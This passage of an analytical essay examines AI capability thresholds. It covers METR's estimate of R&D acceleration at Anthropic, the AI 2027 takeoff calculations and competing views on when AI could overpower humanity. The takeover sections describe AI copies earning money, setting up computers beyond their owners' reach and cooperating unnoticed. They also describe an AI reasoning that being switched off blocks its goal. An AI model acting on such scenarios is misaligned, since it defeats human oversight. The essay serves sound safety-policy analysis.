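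### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work inside the company began on August 12, ended on October 29 and took up the time of roughly two and a half full-time employees. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

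METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment agreed, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
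| 95 percent confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row casts the most doubt on the headline figure. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent improvement look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The 1.9 also depends on models that only Anthropic can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. He adds that with public models alone, one could still argue that the only change was a single jump at Mythos. An outsider who follows only released products would therefore learn of an acceleration late,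 if at all.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If so, the model in which half the work can never be sped up describes Anthropic poorly, at least for now.

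Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of bottlenecks. The evidence still public is mainly the capability index, the part that changes most with the analyst's choices. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more generally that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that this evidence is not good enough to measure the trend or forecast it.

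News coverage left out most of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because METR's other experiments found AI weaker where success is hard to check.

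### Had Anthropic crossed it?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded on November 6 that the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic had written in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that month, in the filing that Zinner's newsletter covered, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on models it expected to build.

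METR's central figures put the measured pace at 1.9 times the old one, close to the threshold of two. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be on either side. The threshold is harder to meet if the comparison is with a world without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and other causes supplied a fifth of the increase, it would have reached about 1.2 without AI's help. AI would then have made progress 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

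But Anthropic's definition covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and the trend was upward. Mowshowitz points out that the safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, from about six weeks before METR's assessment, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. With the measured figure at 1.9 and still rising, a company that waited to measure 2.0 would lose some of the time the threshold was meant to provide, in exchange for a little more certainty. Declaring the threshold met was the reasonable decision, though an observer couldn't reach that conclusion from the number alone.

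Most of the estimates were already above one and a half times the old pace, and the policy gives no reason for setting the threshold at two instead. Anthropic does say it might make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with lighter precautions.

### A baseline nobody can rerun

Anthropic's threshold uses a past human pace in two ways, which have not remained equally usable. The comparison with the fastest earlier period needs only old records. The models of 2024 still exist, and anyone with access can test them on new benchmarks. An analyst in 2030 will be able to say how much faster AI is improving than it was in 2024, just as an economist can compare growth today with growth in the 1950s.

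Even those records don't show the pace of people working alone, because programmers at AI companies used AI assistants throughout the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that help already made progress 20 percent faster, a pace 1.9 times that of the period is 2.3 times the pace of unaided people. An analyst could choose an earlier period, such as 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic's original wording used, but the field was smaller then, and many of today's benchmarks didn't exist or were too hard for any model.

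The comparison with what would happen now without AI is harder to make, because it requires a control group and no leading laboratory has one. Anthropic could ask a few teams to stop using AI for a month, and the drop in their output would be useful to know. But their pace would not be the human pace, because they would be out of practice at writing code by hand and would have to work with a large amount of software that Claude wrote. They would do worse than the same people did in 2023, so the measured contribution of AI would be too large. The measured contribution would also grow every year as people forgot more, even if the AI stayed the same.

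Comparison with a laboratory that had never used AI wouldn't solve the problem either, since that laboratory would have hired different people and tried different things. METR has begun comparing people who have a newer model with people who have an older one. A series of such comparisons could show how much each generation of models adds. The first, between people without AI and people with an early model, would have to come from trials that are already several years old.

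The past human pace is still usable for noticing that AI progress has sped up, provided that a company fixes the period, the index and the method before it sees the result. It is close to useless for deciding how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR's 80 percent is an informed judgement on this question, and METR calls it substantially uncertain after eleven weeks of privileged access.

### Limits that leave people out

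Some of the people who run AI laboratories are already looking for a measure that doesn't depend on the human pace of research. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend since GPT-3.5 in his company's pretraining loss, which is a model's prediction error after the first stage of training. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their AI.

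Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. With a limit on loss, a company would also not have to decide whether a gain came from AI, new staff or more computers.

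He is less convinced that a limit can be based on loss. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore keep its loss the same and still turn the same pretrained model into a much better researcher. Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, which makes it harder to rely on limiting computing power instead. A loss figure also doesn't show by itself when a model becomes dangerous, so somebody would still have to find out what models with a given loss can do before setting the limit.

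## How the choice of threshold changes which scenarios look plausible

Nobody can test AI systems that don't exist yet, so forecasters use scenarios and models to judge what might happen beyond a given threshold. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027.

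In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out the calculations behind the story. They define four milestones, assume that AI reaches the first in March 2027, and estimate when the others would follow if the company got no more computing power for training.

| Milestone | Standard | Median date | Speed of software research, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | As good as the company's best coder but 30 times as fast, with 30 copies per human researcher | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times |
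| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all AI research | July 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Also twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Twice as far above the best professional as the best is above the median, at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 times |

The first two milestones require AI to match people in quality and greatly exceed them in speed and number. The last two require a multiple of the gap between two groups of people, rather than a multiple of one person's ability.

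### Four meanings of "twice"

Suppose a company's best researcher is worth ten median ones. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiplications, the gap between them is a factor of ten. An AI ahead of the best researcher by twice that gap would be worth 10 × 10, or 100, researchers as good as the best one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's full definition also describes the AI as "2 doublings more" above the best researcher than the best is above the median. If the best researcher is ten times as good as the median, that gap is about 3.3 doublings, so the AI would be 5.3 doublings above the best researcher, or 40 times as good. If the gap is instead measured by subtraction, it equals nine median researchers, and an AI twice that far above the best researcher would be worth 28 median researchers, or 2.8 of the best one. An AI twice as good as the best researcher would be worth 20 median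 ones.

| Meaning of "twice" | AI relative to the best, if the best is worth 10 median researchers | If the best is worth 4 | If the best is worth 3.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the gap, in logarithms | 100 times | 16 times | 10.6 times |
| Two doublings more than the gap | 40 times | 16 times | 13 times |
| Twice the gap, on an ordinary scale | 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| Twice the best | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

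Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the two logarithmic versions as the same, but the versions agree only if the best researcher is worth exactly four median researchers. Their calculations use twice the gap in logarithms because they think this fits how researchers' abilities are distributed.

The 3.25 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked them how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people instead of its median people. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for "research taste" alone, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Given these answers, the forecast's superintelligent researcher is about ten times as good as the best human at research taste.

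### How "twice" becomes 19 years

For each step between milestones, the forecast starts with the time people would need without AI help, then divides it by how much AI speeds them up. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that by the time AI matches a median researcher, people will have done the equivalent of 10 years of research at the 2025 rate. They guess that another five years of human work would produce an AI as good as the best researcher. Total research would then have grown by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15.

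If "twice" means twice the gap in logarithms, the total is multiplied by 1.5 two more times, which takes it from 15 years to about 34. The step from the best researcher to the superintelligent one then needs another 19 years of human work. The other meanings of "twice" give different answers, which are based on Kokotajlo and Lifland's rough assumption that the first gap is a fivefold difference in ability.

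| Meaning of "twice" | Years of human work beyond the best researcher |
|---|---|
| Twice the gap, in logarithms | 19 |
| Two doublings more than the gap | 17 |
| Twice the gap, on an ordinary scale | 4 |
| Twice the best | 3 |

The logarithmic definition also magnifies uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the five years could be anything from one to 25, so their 80 percent interval for the next step runs from 2.3 to 380 years. For the last step, to superintelligence at everything, their median is 95 years and the interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. They think the top of that interval is probably too high.

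AI help shortens these periods. Software research runs at 25 times the human pace at the start of the 19-year step and 250 times at the end, so the step takes less than four months. The 95-year step takes about two months. An AI that was simply twice as good as the best researcher would need three more years of work at the human pace than one that equalled the best, so at 25 times that pace it would arrive within about six weeks. In this scenario, a government that waited for "twice the best human" would have less than five months before superintelligence.

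The speed-ups are even less certain than the years. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods to estimate the 25-fold speed-up. Adding up all the ways AI could help gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. Two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24. The 250-fold speed-up is the 25 multiplied by the superintelligent researcher's tenfold advantage in taste, so it also depends on the meaning of "twice". If the AI were only twice as good as the best researcher, the same reasoning would give 50.

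Critics often cite Amdahl's law, arguing that the parts of research AI can't speed up would limit overall progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this limit applies only if researchers keep running the same experiments. An AI that chose experiments five times as valuable could make progress five times as fast without running experiments any faster.

Lifland has since acknowledged other problems. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, he called the estimates of human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Three professional forecasters who estimated them put the 19-year step at a median of 11.5 years, and expected it to take a year with AI help instead of four months.

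### A new model and a new definition

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a replacement, *AI Futures Model*. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff. This standard is easier to meet than the superhuman coder, because the AI only has to match the productivity of the existing staff working without AI.

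The new model also measures the gap in standard deviations. An analyst places an AI on this scale by estimating what share of researchers it would outperform if they could be drawn endlessly from parallel Earths. In a company of 100 researchers, the best would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent researcher has to be five above that, or 7.5 above the median. About one person in 30 trillion would be that good, so the scale requires extrapolating far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

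This definition matches twice the gap on a logarithmic scale if each standard deviation multiplies research ability by the same amount, and twice the gap on an ordinary scale if each adds the same amount. If the best researcher is worth ten median ones, the AI would have to be 100 times as good as the best in the first case and 2.8 times as good in the second. We can't settle which case is right by studying people, because no one is that far above the best researcher.

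A company can also raise the threshold by hiring. Suppose the best of its 100 researchers is worth four median ones, and each standard deviation multiplies ability by the same amount. If the company grew to 10,000 similar researchers, its best would be worth about eight median ones. To count as superintelligent, an AI researcher would then have to be 70 times as good as the company's best researcher instead of 16 times, even though the hiring would not have made AI any safer.

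To count as superintelligent, an AI must be able to do 95 percent of American remote jobs at twice the gap. The "median professional" here is the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, if they had all trained for the job. This makes professions comparable, but nobody can assemble and test such a group.

### When the gap speeds itself up

The gap between the best and median researchers affects the speed of progress as well as the definition of superintelligence. Better research taste makes experiments more valuable, which leads to better software and so to an AI with still better taste. Two quantities determine whether this loop speeds up or slows down. One, m, is how much research effort improves for each tenfold gain in software efficiency. The other, β, is how much more total research the next tenfold gain requires, both measured in powers of ten. If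 taste alone drives progress, each doubling of research speed takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the last.

With Lifland's median settings, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. But doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations, which could produce an intelligence explosion without any more computing power.

The result depends heavily on how much better the best researchers are than the median. Lifland had estimated the best researcher's taste at 3.7 times the median. If m grows with the logarithm of that ratio, as the framework implies, a ratio of about 5.3 would keep the doublings at a constant length, and a higher ratio would make each doubling shorter than the last. With the ratio of 3.25 from the survey of eight people, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. In this model, a wider gap among people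 therefore makes superintelligence arrive sooner, even though a superintelligence must then be further above the best human.

Lifland adjusted the model's results for things it leaves out, such as the automation of chip production. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year of an automated coder at 30 percent, and within three years at 60 percent. In the podcast interview he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten.

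### Dates that move when the standard moves

The new model's median date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the old model's. Most of the change came from improvements to the model rather than from new evidence. The old model assumed that AI which doubled researchers' speed would keep software progress twice as fast forever, so it did not account for discoveries getting harder to find.

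In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had estimated. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

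A single assumption about how time horizons grow can make a much larger difference. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a METR research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the question.

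Kwa's model has eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons. In it, AI automates a growing share of research tasks but never all of them. In the median run, AI automates 99 percent of the tasks in 2032, and by 2035 research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times as high. AI would never meet a threshold that required it to replace every researcher, even though AI research would have sped up enormously.

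In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began using AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives their programmers as measures alongside time horizons. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI as without it, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He assumed that the speed-up's excess over 1 would double every five months. Growth from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028. If the present speed-up were fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the date would be about eight months earlier.

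All three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the settings for each measure and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. They compared events with AI 2027 and found that progress had been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

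These forecasts are about when AI will reach a given ability if nobody deliberately slows it down. People who accept the same dates can still disagree about which ability would be dangerous.

### Danger below human level

*Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022), an essay on an internet forum, argues that the dangerous level must be below general human ability. An AI that was outstanding at strategy and persuasion might manipulate governments into a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognise a picture or control a robot. The essay also makes Grace's point that an AI with general human ability would already far surpass people in some areas, such as memory and speed.

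A weakness in AI is reassuring only if the harm requires the missing skill. The Hugging Face breach supports this view, because even models newer than the ones involved fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee. A government watching for AI that could do any job would have missed the abilities that made the breach possible.

The essay suggests examining properties of the AI instead, such as how broad its abilities are, how well it understands the world, and whether it recognises itself as part of that world. An AI that understands its own situation may work out that it can't achieve its goal if somebody switches it off. The essay leaves out internet access because an AI's owner can grant it later without changing the AI. It compares this to dynamite, which is dangerous even before anybody brings a match.

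One commenter objects to comparing AI with dynamite because dynamite changes little after it leaves the factory, while an AI that keeps learning can acquire dangerous abilities through contact with the world. Another commenter imagines an AI that predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. Such an AI might match people in most fields without threatening humanity's existence, because it would keep behaving like a person.

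The imitator example is a good argument against treating human-level ability as sufficient for danger. It doesn't show that weaker AI is safe, since an AI could imitate a skilled criminal. The bigger, practical problem with the essay's proposal is that it doesn't say how much strategic awareness or breadth is too much, and the essay acknowledges that there may be no absolute limits. Thresholds for particular abilities, such as those for weapons and hacking, avoid this problem when experts can explain how the ability would lead to harm.

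### Danger at human level, from numbers and speed

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 essay, "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", that AI could overpower people without being cleverer than them. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year.

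If those copies had a common aim that people opposed, they could earn money, recruit human allies and set up computers out of their owners' reach. Karnofsky considers only whether they could win, and leaves their motives for other essays. By this reasoning, a threshold set at human level is too high, because the danger begins as soon as AI reaches it.

The argument depends on how many copies there would be, and estimates differ widely. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect OpenBrain to run about 200,000 automated researchers on 5 percent of its computers, which implies about 4 million if it used all its computers. That is perhaps a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure, though they expect each copy to work much faster than a person. The number of copies also depends on cost. An AI that matches a security consultant but uses $400,000 of computing on each job could not be run as millions of copies.

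Copies also share the same weaknesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a lack of diversity would reduce the research speed of a workforce of copies to between 28 and 95 percent of what it would otherwise be. The effect could be worse in a conflict, because defenders who found one flaw could use it against millions of opponents, just as the trap that defeats the Go program KataGo works against every copy of it.

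People would also have AI on their side, unless the copies guarding their computers joined the other copies. The copies would have to cooperate unnoticed while people still controlled all the computers. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest in a world where companies already rely on millions of copies and find it expensive to switch them off. A threshold based only on ability can't distinguish that world from one where the same AI runs in a single locked laboratory.

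### An abrupt threshold near or above human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think small improvements in AI could have enormous consequences. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare people with chimpanzees. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but people went to the Moon and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. Somewhere between the two, a modest difference in brains produced an immense difference in power. AI might cross a similar threshold without anybody knowing in advance where it is.

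Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish the time before an AI could defeat humanity from the time after. Developers can correct their mistakes before that point, but they won't get another chance if an AI passes it with the wrong aims. Safety methods therefore have to work after that point even though they can only be tested before it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a company can't find the dangerous level by approaching it gradually, and a threshold at twice human level could be far too late.

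In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution did not select them for their ability to develop technology, so it is unsurprising that they are bad at it. AI companies, in contrast, try to make every model as useful as possible. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving itself, somebody will therefore probably build one that is fairly good at it, and the world will already be changing quickly.

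So far AI has mostly developed as Christiano expected, with steady gains on many measures and a gradual rise in how much it helps researchers. But steady gains in ability can still lead to sudden jumps in what an AI can accomplish. If an attack has 32 steps, as in the AI Security Institute's simulated network, and a mistake at any step ruins it, an AI that makes mistakes at 10 percent of steps succeeds 3 percent of the time. Halving its errors raises that to 19 percent, and halving them again raises it to 44 percent. The threat would seem sudden to an observer who counted only successful attacks, though measuring errors at each step could have revealed it earlier.

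This is a reason to set thresholds on the parts of a dangerous task as well as on the whole. It doesn't completely answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because nobody knows all the steps by which a superintelligence might defeat humanity.

### When being a little better is not enough

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in a 2022 essay, "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", that an AI somewhat more intelligent than any individual person might not have much power. She points out that people dominate other animals because they cooperate and inherit knowledge and tools from many generations, rather than because each person is clever. Someone raised alone in a forest would have little power.

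She adds that people using AI tools may keep up with AI agents that act for themselves. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, also leave little room for improvement. The usual argument for AI takeover seems to prove too much, since it would also apply to corporations. They outperform individuals and pursue goals that differ from everybody else's, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity.

Handicap chess lets us compare an advantage in skill with a disadvantage in resources. In January 2016 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against the program Komodo, which gave him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo was rated roughly 500 points higher, which implies odds of about 18 to 1 in equal games. With the handicaps, Komodo won one game and drew three. That score of 2.5 to 1.5 corresponds to an advantage of only about 90 rating points.

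The handicaps therefore cancelled about 400 points, or more than three doublings of the odds. A program "twice as good" as Nakamura, with a 120-point advantage, would probably have lost the match. Four games are too few for a precise estimate, but the match illustrates Grace's point because a small material advantage was worth more than a doubling of skill.

A handicap is less useful against an opponent that has prepared for it. Developers have trained a version of the program Leela Chess Zero to start without its queen, the most valuable piece. It can beat strong amateurs in fast games by setting traps that a person with only seconds to think will probably fall into. With more time, a strong player can usually avoid the traps and win with the extra queen. The size of the disadvantage that skill can overcome therefore depends partly on how quickly the weaker side has to act.

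Chess also differs from the world in ways that weaken Grace's case. Unlike a player who starts without a knight and can't buy another, an AI that starts without money could earn some. Companies are also giving AI resources voluntarily. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so an AI with bad aims might begin with access to many resources that a human intruder would have to steal.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that there is substantial room above human ability, at least in research. They point out that the best researchers are far ahead of the median, and they see no sign that gains shrink near the top. They suspect that a million Earths would produce somebody with about ten times the research taste of the best human alive, and that AI could go further because its designers can change far more than evolution did. They describe this as highly speculative. Even if they are right, AI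 might not need to improve that much to win, and Grace's argument about resources would still apply.

### Which thresholds would warn in time

A threshold gives useful warning only if the time between crossing it and the harm is longer than the response takes. One set exactly where the danger begins gives no warning. But if the threshold is far too low, companies and governments may abandon expensive precautions after ten years without harm.

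Suppose a government needs a year to respond to runaway AI research. Lifland estimated in December 2025 that there is about a 70% chance of superintelligence arriving at least a year after an automated coder. The roughly 30% chance of having less time is a large risk to accept, so an earlier signal, such as a doubling in the pace of research, is more suitable. A company can also measure a doubled pace before AI replaces anybody, as METR did at Anthropic. Waiting for an AI twice as good as the best researcher would be much riskier, because superintelligence follows within months in the AI 2027 forecast.

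If scarce expertise is the main barrier to making weapons, a threshold above the level of the best specialist comes too late, but if the barrier is laboratory skill, even a threshold at that level may come too early. Takeover by AI is the hardest of the three to judge, because the four positions imply different thresholds. The table compares AI with the relevant specialist for misuse, with a company's own staff for research, and with the best people generally for takeover.

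| Scenario | Matching threshold | Doubled threshold | Threshold far above human level | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to make a weapon | Too late if partial help is enough; in time if the attacker needs a full specialist and the company tests before release | Too late | Too late | Attackers mainly lack knowledge; if they lack laboratory skill, a matching score on written tests warns too early |
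| AI research runs away | Probably in time for AI that replaces coders | In time for twice the pace of research; too late for twice the best researcher | Too late | The response takes a year, and superintelligence usually comes more than a year after automated coding |
| AI takes over | Too late if specific skills or sheer numbers are enough; too early if Grace is right | Too late if the danger begins at or near human level; in time if Grace is right and progress is slow | Too late, even if the danger begins only there | The AI has aims that people oppose and enough access to act on them |
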